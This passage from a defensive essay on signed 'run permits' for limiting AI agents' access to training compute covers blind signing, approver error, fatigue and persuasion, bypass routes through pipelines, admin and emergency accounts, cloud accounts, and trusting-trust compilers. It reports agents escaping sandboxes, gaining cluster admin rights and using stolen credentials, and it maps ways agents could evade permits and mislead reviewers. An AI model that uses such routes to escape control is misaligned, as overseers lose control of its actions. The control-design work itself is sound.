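AEGIS detected leaks too late to protect small secrets. In the real tests, the agents sent out between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected the leak. The simulated attacks sent almost exactly the same amounts in total, so nearly all of the data had apparently already gone. An Ed25519 private key is 32 bytes long, so AEGIS might limit the theft of a large dataset but would not protect a signing key that an agent could read. This is another reason to keep the key for run permits off the cluster.

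AEGIS has two larger gaps as a control on unauthorised training runs. Its profiles can limit a job's run time, memory and machines, but none of the tested attacks tried to take extra computing power. Its design also depends on the operating system, the collector and the scheduler being trustworthy. The agents that gained administrator rights over an OpenAI cluster in July would have broken that condition.

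AEGIS could still complement a permit by covering behaviour that digests and budgets can't. Its profile can come from a user, a template or a language model that infers suitable limits from the task description. Li and colleagues say people should review the profile where security matters most. If the permit contained the profile's digest, the approvers would sign the agent's behavioural limits together with its budget, and the agent could not later switch to a looser profile under the same permit.

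## How can the people who approve a run know what they are signing?

Each approver of permit 0147 would sign a short file that consists largely of digests, and nobody can tell from a digest what code or weights it stands for. Approvers would learn that from a screen, and probably also from a written summary, both produced by other software. An agent with no access to the signing keys might therefore still obtain genuine signatures by changing what the approvers see.

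Cryptocurrency firms have a lot of experience with this problem, because they often protect large sums with offline keys and several signers. They call it blind signing, which *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) defines as approving opaque signatures without understanding them. In February 2025, blind signing led to the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded up to then.

### What Bybit's signers saw

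Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its ether (the Ethereum network's currency) in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline. Three people had to sign each transfer out of it, using hardware devices that held their keys. On 21 February they approved what Bybit (2025) described as a routine, scheduled transfer to one of its online wallets.

Bybit's signers reviewed transfers on a website run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. Attackers had broken into a Safe{Wallet} developer's laptop, as the company confirmed in a statement covered in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The attackers altered the website to misbehave only for Bybit. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last of the three signers, said that the web address was genuine and the transaction on the screen looked correct, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. But the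 website sent a different request to the signers' hardware devices. By approving it, the signers replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the attackers had written.

The attackers then emptied the wallet. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether. The FBI put it at about $1.5 billion and attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). All three signatures were genuine and met the wallet's rules, so the attackers never needed the keys.

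Zhou said he hadn't checked the data on his hardware device before he signed. Checking might not have saved the money. Rivas and colleagues recreated the real and false requests on a common wallet program and on a hardware device with a screen, and found that signers could easily mistake one for the other. Most of the data was unreadable. The most important difference was in one field, which had changed from 0 to 1, and Bybit had made a legitimate transaction with a 1 in that field the month before. The attackers had also made their instruction look like an ordinary transfer.

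Rivas and colleagues fault the signers for trusting the website and Bybit for its choice of wallet. Bybit needed only simple transfers but used a general-purpose wallet that could carry out almost any instruction. A wallet built for transfers alone could have displayed each one in readable form and wouldn't have needed the type of instruction the attackers exploited.

Extra checks on the same computers may not help either. In October 2024 attackers compromised several developers' devices and used a similar trick to take about $50 million from Radiant Capital, another cryptocurrency business. CertiK reports that neither inspecting the interface nor simulating the transaction exposed the fraud.

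### A display that the network can't change

The device that signs a run permit should also decode the bytes it is about to sign and show the decisive fields in plain words on its own screen. European payment rules contain a weaker version of this, called dynamic linking. The code that authenticates a payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and must stop working if either changes. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes going further, with several independent signers that each decode the exact bytes and don't rely on anyone else's display.

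A laptop connected to an HSM with no screen would break this rule. Each approver could instead have a small offline device with its own screen and key that reads the permit from a QR code. For permit 0147, its screen might show "4,096 accelerators, 983,040 hours in total, 1 to 11 March, own machines and storage only, starting from Model B, checkpoint of 14 February."

This is feasible because a permit has about ten fields with fixed meanings, whereas an Ethereum transaction can contain instructions inside other instructions. Adding a free-text field for extra options would make it infeasible.

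A run permit should also not be able to change who the approvers are, which keys the machines trust, or what software checks the permits. Bybit's signers approved a change of that kind disguised as a routine transaction. If these changes have their own file format, key and ceremony, the devices that sign run permits can refuse everything except run permits. The approvers would still have to trust the devices' manufacturer, and the Bybit attack began at a supplier, so buying from more than one manufacturer would be sensible.

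### What a person can check directly

With a trustworthy display, an approver can settle some questions alone:

| Fact | What the approver can check directly | What needs other help |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 4,096 accelerators for ten days is 983,040 hours | Whether the research needs that much |
| Duration | The start and end dates | How long similar runs have taken |
| Network rights | Which of a few standard options the permit grants | Whether the machines enforce it |
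| Starting weights | The model's name and date | Whether the name belongs to that digest, and how capable the model is |
| Training data | The names of the data sets | What the data contains |
| Code | Which reviewed version it is | What it does |

Approvers can trust the names in this table only if each name is reliably linked to its digest. If the device showed only a digest, approvers would have to compare 64 characters with a printed list, and many would check only the first four and last four. An agent that could vary some unimportant part of a file would need about 4.3 billion attempts (16<sup>8</sup>) to match those eight characters, and a modern GPU can compute billions of hashes a second. The device should therefore check the whole digest itself against a register of names and digests that people signed at an earlier ceremony.

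No display can make the code's behaviour obvious. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about AI agents and files, and attributes 31 of them partly to approval prompts that showed commands but not their effects. For instance, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. A permit that names a training script has the same problem.

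### Getting help with the code

A fixed template reduces how much approvers have to review. An organisation might have a template for continuing a known training recipe, with the code, data and network rights already settled and blanks only for the size and dates. This is close to the purpose-built wallet that Rivas and colleagues recommend. Templates suit repeated work, but researchers often want a large run to try something new, and a template that accepts any new script does not settle what code will run.

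For new work, an expert could read only the differences from an earlier approved run. Reading 300 changed lines in a codebase of 200,000 might take an afternoon. But a small difference can have a large effect, as the single digit in the Bybit transaction did. Changing the version number of one software package can bring in thousands of lines that the comparison doesn't show. Small changes that each look harmless beside the previous run can also add up to a different project, so reviewers should sometimes compare a request with a much older one.

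Reviewers also need to know that the container image was built from the code they read. Independent builds can confirm this, as they can for the offline machine's software, but they don't show what the code does. Two untampered builds of the same code can also have different digests for harmless reasons, such as a timestamp in a file. Making a build fully reproducible takes substantial work when the software has many dependencies, as training software usually does.

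A different AI model could read all 200,000 lines. It should preferably come from another developer, because two copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things. Even models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. An agent could also plant comments in the code to mislead the reviewing model.

The approvers would then receive the model's conclusion as one more summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attackers to use harmless-looking summaries to exploit reviewers' trust in machines. It would help if the model answered fixed questions, such as where the job sends data, and cited the relevant lines so that an expert could check a random sample of the answers. It would be sensible to let the model's objection stop a request, but still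 require the approvers' signatures when the model approves.

### How much protection does a second approver add?

Suppose each approver misses a bad request one time in ten. If two approvers make their mistakes independently, both miss it one time in a hundred. But if every mistake comes from a misleading summary that both of them read, both still miss it one time in ten.

Real cases probably lie between these extremes. Let *q* be the share of bad requests for which the summary misleads everyone, and let *r* be the chance that an approver misses any other bad request. The chance that all *n* approvers miss a bad request is *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*<sup>*n*</sup>. If *q* is 5% and *r* is about 5.3%, a single approver misses one bad request in ten.

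| Approvers | All miss it, if errors are independent | All miss it, if half the errors come from a shared summary | All miss it, if every error does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

In the middle case, the third approver adds almost nothing, and later ones would add even less. Bybit's three signers all relied on the same altered website, so their case is close to the right-hand column. An organisation with three approvers would therefore gain more from giving them different sources of information than from appointing a fourth. One could read the code changes, another could compare the request with the research plan, and the third could speak to the researcher in person.

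The figures also apply only when particular people must approve, whereas Permit 0147 needs any three of five approvers. If a bad request goes to all five and their errors are independent, at least three of them miss it about 0.9% of the time, nearly nine times the rate for three named people.

Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, required even fewer signatures, since any two members of its five-person Security Council could act. It lost about $280 million on 1 April 2026 (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*). Attackers had deceived two council members into pre-signing transactions that handed over administrative control, according to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*. If an attacker can try all five members and each has a one in ten chance of being fooled, at least two will be fooled about 8% of the time, which is hardly better than the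 10% risk of relying on one person.

Transactions on the network that Drift used normally lapse after about 90 seconds, but the ones its members signed also used a feature that kept them valid indefinitely. A run permit's end date prevents this, provided that approvers refuse permits with end dates far in the future.

An agent might also try again after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reports that agents are designed to look for alternative routes when they are denied permission. If two independent approvers together miss one bad request in a hundred, an agent that submits 50 different versions has about a 39% chance of getting one through. The approvers should keep every refused request on record and review a new version beside the old one. One refusal should also halt a request until all the approvers have discussed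 it, so that nobody can get the three signatures by going only to the most agreeable approvers.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

An approver's miss rate probably doesn't stay at one in ten. It can rise because of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

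Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments they left on specific lines fell by 22%. Reviewers whose approval rate rose substantially left fewer comments, but those whose rate barely changed did not.

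AI agents improved during 2025, so reviewers may have had good reason to approve more AI-written code. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They found that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But that comparison doesn't show whether the AI-written code got better or reviewers checked it less carefully. The drop in comments is the best evidence of reduced scrutiny, though it is indirect because better code would also need fewer comments.

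Users of coding agents sometimes give up reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 80 of its 290 reports to users who had set their agents to proceed without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe, and that the safest escalation rate is below 100%. Run permits start with an advantage because they cover only large runs, but an organisation would lose it by extending the same ceremony to every small job.

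Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long streaks of approvals. An organisation could also add known bad requests to the approvers' queue, much as airport security staff are shown fictional weapons on their X-ray screens. The exercise should end before anyone signs, so that it can't produce a valid permit for a harmful run. Measuring an approver's miss rate this way would take a long time. An approver who caught all twelve test requests in a year could still have a true miss rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence.

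### Persuasion by AI systems

An AI agent might still persuade an attentive approver to sign. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, AI systems or humans tried to change people's views on British policy questions. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

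In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI systems lost their advantage over debaters who had extra coaching when the researchers held them to roughly human length and speed. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were nearly as likely to feel that a partner had lied when the claims were true as when they were false.

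None of this research tested approvers. The participants were online volunteers with little at stake, and changing someone's mind about a policy is different from getting an engineer to sign a permit. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about the topic (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less), which is mildly encouraging for expert approvers. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but this offers little protection for permits because an agent only has to be convincing until the approver signs.

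The results support keeping agents out of conversation with approvers and limiting requests to a short, fixed form. But a word limit wouldn't make an agent's writing harmless, since the slowed-down AI systems still matched the coached debaters. A ban on direct contact would also be incomplete, because a researcher could ask an agent to draft the case for a run and then present it in person. The approvers should ask the researcher to explain the run without notes, and check any claim that matters against a source that neither the researcher nor the agent wrote.

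### Choosing the approvers

The person who understands a run best is usually on the team that wants it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends overseers who have the expertise to judge the work and do not benefit from its approval. These aims conflict when only a few people understand a new training method. A panel can satisfy both if some members supply the expertise and others the independence.

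For permit 0147, the five approvers might be a researcher from another team, a security engineer, a safety researcher, someone from finance or operations, and an outsider with no financial interest in the company. ICANN already relies on outside key holders for the DNS root. The requesting team could explain the run, but none of its members would sign.

The cluster can enforce part of this if its machines store each approver's public key with a label for the approver's group. The admission check can then require signatures from three different groups, one of them outside the company, so that two friends in one department can't supply most of a quorum. This favours separate signatures over threshold signing, because a single combined signature usually doesn't reveal who took part.

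Such a rule makes collusion harder, but three people can still conspire. Rotating the approvers makes it harder to know in advance whom to recruit. It also increases the number of people who have held signing authority, so the machines have to stop accepting each key when its holder leaves the panel.

Guarding against coercion requires a delay as well as more people, because a person under threat may appear calm even when signing in front of witnesses. If the cluster waited 24 hours after the last signature before starting a run, and any one approver could cancel during that time, a coerced approver would have a chance to reach safety and withdraw consent. A deceived approver would also have time to notice the mistake. The machines would have to enforce the delay themselves, using a trustworthy clock and a record of when the permit arrived. Approvers would also need a way to cancel that an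 agent couldn't block.

Approvers will probably face pressure at work far more often than threats. An approver whose manager has promised a model by Friday may sign a request that needs another day of study. Approvers therefore shouldn't report to the head of the team that wants the run, and their pay shouldn't depend on the model's release date. An outside approver is freer from this pressure only if the company can't quietly replace someone who refuses, so removing an approver should require signatures from the rest of the panel.

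## Which routes to computing power bypass the permit, and how can they be closed?

Approvers control only the jobs that need their signatures, even if they never make a mistake. A cluster has many ways to start a program on an accelerator, and its owners may not know all of them. Drawing provisioning as a graph is a good way to find those that don't need a permit.

### Provisioning as a graph

Access can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for every account, program and machine, and an arrow from one dot to another wherever control of the first can cause something to happen at the second. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) used a graph like this to study how attackers spread through a company's network. In its example, Alice is logged in to her desktop computer and belongs to a project group that administers a test machine. An attacker who takes over the desktop can therefore take over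 the test machine, although each permission looks reasonable by itself. Removing Alice from the group deletes one arrow and breaks the path.

A reviewer can test a permit by deleting every arrow that the cluster blocks when the permit is missing. If a path still leads from the agent to running accelerators, the agent can bypass the permit.

Here is a small example:

| Arrow | Reason for it | Needs a permit? |
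|---|---|---|
| Agent → researcher's account | The agent runs on the researcher's computer | No |
| Researcher's account → training queue | Researchers submit jobs | No |
| Training queue → accelerators | The scheduler starts admitted jobs | Yes |
| Researcher's account → code repository | Researchers change the settings of services | No |
| Code repository → deployment pipeline | The pipeline applies every accepted change | No |
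| Deployment pipeline → accelerators | The pipeline starts inference services | No |

Removing the link from the training queue blocks the obvious route to computing power, but the agent can still go through the researcher's account, the code repository and the deployment pipeline. This path is easy to overlook because the people who added the permit were thinking about training and those who built the pipeline were thinking about inference. Requiring a permit for the pipeline's jobs closes it.

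That fix works only until someone adds another route to the accelerators. Checking the permit on each machine, just before it launches a job, is safer because every route ends there. This also covers routes that miss the control plane's checks. Kubernetes warns that some changes to a cluster bypass both admission control and the audit log. One such route is the static pod, which a machine starts from its own local configuration. Another is writing directly to the cluster's database, which skips the validation that the API server performs before it writes a job there (Kubernetes, 2018).

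Some steps need two things at once, such as a password and an open network connection. The analyst should draw the arrow if the agent could ever have both. This will produce some false alarms, but omitting the arrow could hide a real path.

An ordinary access review probably wouldn't find the path through the pipeline. *Rethinking Identity Risk Through Attack Paths* (Today's General Counsel) explains that the access graphs used in audits show which users have access to which resources, while attackers chain permissions. SpecterOps (2025), which sells software for finding such chains, reports that companies almost always focus on their most powerful identities. The pipeline in the example has no administrative role, so it might not be among them.

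Dunagan and colleagues tested their system, Heat-ray, on the records of an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. It proposed small sets of arrows to remove and learned from the proposals that administrators accepted. The changes cut by 96% the number of machines from which an attacker could reach much of the organisation. That is a large improvement for an office network, but one remaining path is enough to bypass a permit. Closing every known path is more realistic for a training cluster, which has fewer identities and a single target to protect.

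### Approved runs put to another use

An approved run already has its accelerators, so an agent that can change what the run does needs no new permit. The permit's digests fix the code the run starts with, but that code can read new instructions later. If a training script reloads its settings from a shared folder every hour, anyone who can write to that folder can redirect the run. The cluster should make such files read-only once the approvers have signed, except for the few settings that the permit allows to vary.

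People can also add programs to a job that is already running. In Slurm, a job's owner can launch more programs on the machines it holds. In Kubernetes, a user with the right permission can open a command line inside a running container. Neither action creates a new job, so a check on new jobs doesn't apply. The cluster could run large jobs under accounts that nobody can log in to, and refuse all connections to those jobs' containers. Researchers could then no longer debug a large run while it is going, though they could often reproduce the problem on a small copy.

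Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the model in training may itself be an agent that runs commands throughout the job. The sandboxes for those commands should be on machines with no accelerators and none of the run's credentials. An agent that escaped its sandbox, as agents did at OpenAI in July, would then be on a machine of little use for training.

### Inference and development machines

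Inference and training can use the same chips. If only jobs labelled "training" need a permit, an agent can bypass it by giving a training run another label. The permit requirement should therefore depend on how many accelerators a job requests, whatever its label.

Inference services run for months, so approvers would have to sign longer permits for them. Such a permit could fix the service's container image and its maximum size. Two further limits would make the service less useful for training:

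- The service can read the model's weights but can't write to the storage that holds checkpoints.
- Each copy of the model can communicate only with the machines that run the same copy.

Suppose a service runs 128 copies of a model on 16 accelerators each. An agent that took over the whole service would have 128 separate groups of 16 accelerators, which are much less useful for training a large model than a connected pool of 2,048. It could still train small models, and it might pass updates between the groups through another service they all use.

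Development machines can bypass the permit because researchers often log in to them directly and run whatever they like, so the scheduler has no job to check. An owner can require people to reserve these machines through the scheduler, and can keep the machines off the fast network that connects the training machines. Researchers could still use the eight accelerators in each machine for experiments, but joining several machines into one large run would be difficult.

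### The confused deputy

A deployment pipeline acts for other people using its own permissions. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes what can go wrong with such programs, using a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run, in a system folder. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file there, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to the folder. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The compiler had permission to change that file even though the user did not, so it overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

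Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, but no way to specify which one it was using for each file. Checking file names wouldn't have solved the problem, because other files in the folder were also sensitive and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program select between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

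Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and give the holder permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and this user had none for the billing file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different, which fits Hardy's experience that adding more rules didn't help.

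A cluster has many possible confused deputies. An autoscaler, for instance, claims more machines for a service when demand rises. An agent with no right to claim machines might still trigger a claim by sending the service many requests. AI agents can be deputies too. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's security testers found several agents that held one person's credentials but would work for any authorised user on the internal network. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI agents will make the problem far more common.

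A run permit can serve as Hardy's capability because it both identifies a run and authorises it. The pipeline should be able to claim accelerators only by presenting the permit for the service it is deploying, so an agent that tricks it into deploying something else gets none. The autoscaler should also work under the service's permit, so that extra requests could raise the number of machines only to the permit's maximum, and those machines would still run the approved image.

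Designers can check whether a program that acts for others can start a large job without presenting someone's permit. If it can, an agent that can influence the program's inputs may be able to start one too.

### Administrators' sessions

Administrators can normally start anything, so an agent that gets into an administrator's session can too. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* describes a group called system:masters whose members bypass every permission check. If a cluster uses an outside program to authorise requests, Kubernetes never sends the group's requests to that program. A permit check at the authorisation step would therefore miss the most powerful users. An admission check does apply to them, but they could delete it. This is another reason for each machine to check permits too.

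According to Dunagan and colleagues, such sessions become exposed because a machine usually stores a credential that lets it act for the people who log in to it. Anyone who controls the machine can use that credential. Administrators should therefore log in only from a few dedicated computers that don't run agents.

Maintenance scripts create the same exposure if they log in to every machine with one powerful account. Instead, a script can create a temporary account on each machine, use it for the task and delete it. Dunagan and colleagues converted one existing script in fewer than 20 lines of code, so the change doesn't necessarily take much work.

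Administrators can also maintain the cluster without the right to launch large jobs. They can restart machines, replace parts and move work elsewhere while remaining subject to the same permit rule as everyone else.

### Account recovery and emergency access

A help desk that can reset an administrator's password can, in effect, act as that administrator. *TAC* (2023), a study of cloud permissions, calls this credential takeover and lists it among five ways for an identity to gain permissions. Others include joining a more powerful group and using another service to change permissions. An AI agent that handles a company's password requests can therefore gain the permissions of every account it can reset.

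Accounts that can change the cluster's controls should have no automatic recovery. Their owners could instead appear in person before two colleagues to regain access. An approver who loses a signing device should get a new key at the next ceremony, and the machines should stop accepting the old one. Nobody should keep a copy of an approver's private key for convenience, because anyone with the copy could sign as that approver.

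Emergency access is harder to avoid, because a cluster that rejects jobs whenever its permit checker is down may also reject the job that would repair the checker. To prevent this, owners commonly exempt the control plane's own programs from the check. That exemption becomes a bypass if an exempt program can run on an accelerator, so the machines that run exempt programs should have no accelerators.

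Companies also keep emergency ("break-glass") accounts for when normal logins fail. Two people could keep the credential for such an account in a safe, and its use should set off an alarm that the account itself can't turn off. What the account can do matters more than how its credential is stored. It needs to be able to stop jobs, restore the control plane and restart runs whose permits are still valid. It doesn't need to be able to start a new run without a permit, since few emergencies require a large new training run to start immediately. If it had that power, anyone who could open the safe could start a run without the three approvers.

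A company may need to rebuild its customer services quickly after a fire or a long power failure. Approvers can prepare by signing permits for the exact services and the backup machines, then storing them with the emergency credential. They would have to replace these permits regularly, because old ones would name out-of-date software.

### Computing power outside the cluster

A company can't enforce its permits on machines that belong to someone else. An agent that rents accelerators from a cloud provider bypasses every check described so far.

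The company's own cloud accounts are the nearest route around the permit. OpenAI reports that in July its agents used stolen cloud credentials to create network equipment in the company's cloud account. An account that can create network equipment can often create machines too. Cloud providers usually limit how many accelerators an account may use, and raise the limit on request. A company can keep that limit at zero in every account that agents might reach, and arrange for the provider to accept requests for an increase only from named people. The permission to change these settings should belong to a separate account that no cluster can use.

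A new account needs a means of payment. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, the 983,040 hours in permit 0147 would cost almost $2 million. A payment card with a $5,000 limit would buy 2,500 hours, or about ten accelerators for ten days. Low card limits therefore prevent a large purchase unless an agent can get hundreds of cards. Larger purchases should go through someone in the finance department who confirms them with the named buyer.

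Payment limits don't help when an agent can get computing power for free. OpenAI reports that one agent ran code in another customer's container on Modal, a cloud platform, through an application that required no login. Blocking outbound connections from the cluster makes it harder for an agent to reach such an application, or to take the company's weights elsewhere and continue training them. But an agent already outside the cluster could train a new model from public data, and only the provider of the computing power could refuse it. A permit scheme should therefore list the accelerators it covers, and its operators should not claim that it controls any others.

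### Who writes the permit check?

An agent that can change the software that checks permits can bypass them without a signing key, and AI agents now write much of the software at some AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and the company considers it conservative. It covers the whole codebase and doesn't give Claude's share of the cluster software, but Claude does work on Anthropic's clusters. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and in about two hours it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix.

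Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That makes it useful for ordinary mistakes but a weak defence for a permit check, because one missed line could be enough to bypass the permit and the reviewer may have the same faults as the writer of the code.

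The permit check should therefore have its own small codebase, which agents can read but not change. A program that reads ten fixed fields, verifies a few signatures and compares some hashes might need 2,000 lines. At 300 lines an afternoon, a person could read all of it in seven afternoons. Agents could still report bugs, but people would write the fixes.

The code then has to get from the reviewers to 1,024 machines without anyone altering it:

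1. Two people review each change and agree on the exact version of the source.
2. Two teams make reproducible builds of that version on separate machines and compare hashes.
3. People sign the hash and a version number offline, using a release key that can't sign run permits.
4. Each machine installs the file only if the signature is valid and the version number is higher than the one it has. An agent then can't reinstall an old version with a known flaw.

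Software companies already use code review, reproducible builds and signed releases. The combination here is an illustration, like the permit itself.

Read-only storage, such as a memory chip that accepts changes only while someone holds down a switch on the machine, can protect each machine's public key from replacement. Changing the key on all 1,024 machines would take about 85 hours of work at five minutes each, which is too slow for a panel whose members rotate. The read-only storage could instead hold one long-lived root key and a spare, and people could use the root key offline to sign each new list of approvers.

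Read-only storage protects the key but not the running program that uses it. An agent with full control of a machine could bypass that program, unless the chip itself would not run without a permit.

### Thompson's compiler

Reviewing the source code and comparing two builds can still miss a flaw if both teams use the same compiler. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) showed how a compiler could insert a flaw that no reader of the source code would find.

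Thompson described changing a compiler for the C programming language so that whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords at login, that program would accept an extra password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this change, so he added a second one that would insert both changes into the new compiler whenever the compiler compiled its own source. After building this compiler once, he could delete both changes from the source, and every later compiler built from the clean source would still contain them.

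A compiler altered in this way could make the permit check accept one extra key. The reviewers would find nothing wrong in the source code, and the two teams' builds would match because both contained the same flaw. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they didn't create themselves, and warned that flaws are harder to find at lower levels, such as the code built into a processor.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) presents a test for such a compiler that uses a second compiler, *T*, of different origin. Let *s* be the suspect compiler's source code, and let *A* be the program that the supplier claims to have built from *s* with an earlier copy of that compiler.

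1. Compile *s* with *T* to get a new compiler, *B*. *B* is a different file from *A*, because *T* produces different instructions, but it should behave as *s* specifies.
2. Compile *s* again, this time with *B*, to get *C*.
3. Compare *C* with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* has not been tampered with, *A* and *B* are two versions of the same compiler and should produce identical output from the same source, so *C* should match *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's changes, *C* won't contain them and the files will differ.

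*T* only has to be free of anything that would affect this test, so an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways to evade it. The suspect compiler also has to give the same output every time. Wheeler recommends repeating the supplier's original build first, and found that this often fails because organisations haven't recorded everything that went into it.

Wheeler proved that the method works under its assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry, and a small, deliberately corrupted one. This is strong evidence that the method is practical, but the method only shows that a compiler matches its source. People still have to read the source for malicious code, and the method doesn't address the processor flaws that worried Thompson.

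An agent would probably try easier routes before corrupting a compiler, so a company should protect the repository and the release key first. Diverse double-compiling is worth adding for the permit check because that program is small and rarely changes. Choosing a small compiler would make the test easier.

### Testing whether the permit covers every route

Operators can begin by listing every identity that can start work on an accelerator, directly or through another program. Nicolas Blank of the consultancy NBConsult recommends recording each workload identity's owner and effective permissions, and removing any permissions without a clear current purpose. He told IT-Online that these identities typically get far less governance than people's accounts, often because they become someone else's technical dependency when a project ends.

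An inventory can miss rare events. Dunagan and colleagues collected logins for about a week, which would miss an account used once a month. If an identity that isn't in the inventory starts a job, the operator should investigate why the entry is missing, even if the job is harmless.

The second test compares the accelerators that are working with those that should be. Suppose that at noon on 4 March the imagined cluster has this authorised work:

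| Authorised use | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Permit 0147 | 4,096 |
| Inference services | 2,048 |
| Small jobs under standing quotas | 1,200 |
| Total | 7,344 |

The other 848 accelerators should be idle. If an idle accelerator uses 100 watts and a busy one uses 600, all 848 should use 84.8 kilowatts. A reading of 148.8 kilowatts would mean that about 128 of them, or 16 machines' worth, were doing unapproved work. The electrical meters should be outside the cluster, where an agent can't alter the readings. Real readings vary with temperature and workload, so a meter for each machine would be more useful than one for the building. Power readings also can't show whether the other 7,344 accelerators are doing approved work.

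The third test is to send harmless requests that the cluster should refuse. Each asks for enough accelerators to need a permit, but the job would only print one line and exit. An operator could send them through seven routes: a researcher's account, the pipeline, the autoscaler, the inference queue, a development machine, an administrator's account and the emergency account. On each route, the operator could try six faults:

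- no permit
- an expired permit
- a permit number that another run has used
- a permit for another cluster
- a changed code digest
- three signatures from one approver

That makes 42 requests, which software could send every night and after every change to the cluster. Most need only old or altered permits. For the last fault, one approver could sign a test file three times at an ordinary ceremony.

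When an operator tests the permit check by submitting jobs without a valid permit, the cluster can reject a job for another reason, such as an exhausted quota, even if the check is broken. A job that waits in the queue hasn't been rejected and may start an hour later. The operator should therefore confirm that the permit check caused each refusal. The tests should also include a small job with a valid permit, which must succeed. Test requests shouldn't be labelled as tests, because altered software could refuse them and still accept other jobs that lack a permit.

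These tests cover only the routes people have thought of. OpenAI warns that agents can combine permissions into paths that aren't apparent when people assess each weakness separately, and that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can open a gap. It recommends using AI agents to attack a company's own security rules continuously. To test a permit, the agents would try to start the one-line job without a valid permit by any route they can find.

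This is probably the best way to find unknown paths, but it would teach the agents how to defeat the control. They should work on an isolated copy of the cluster with a few accelerators and different keys. People should close each path on the real cluster before giving other agents access to the findings. The graph needs similar protection. Dunagan and colleagues analysed only one organisation in detail because the data amounted to a map for compromising its machines. A company should keep its own graph on a computer that the agents in its cluster can't read.

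## Can the chips themselves refuse to run without a licence?

An agent with administrator rights on a machine can replace the program that checks run permits. If the accelerator chip itself would run only with a signed licence, those rights would not be enough, because the agent couldn't produce the signature. It would also struggle to rewrite the chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs the device, because chips such as NVIDIA's H100 check the firmware's signature before they start.

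No AI accelerator on sale appears to require a licence to run. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out how manufacturers might add this requirement to existing chips. The idea is called offline licensing because the chip can check a licence without a network connection. The issuer could keep the key that signs the licences online or offline.

### How a licensed chip would work

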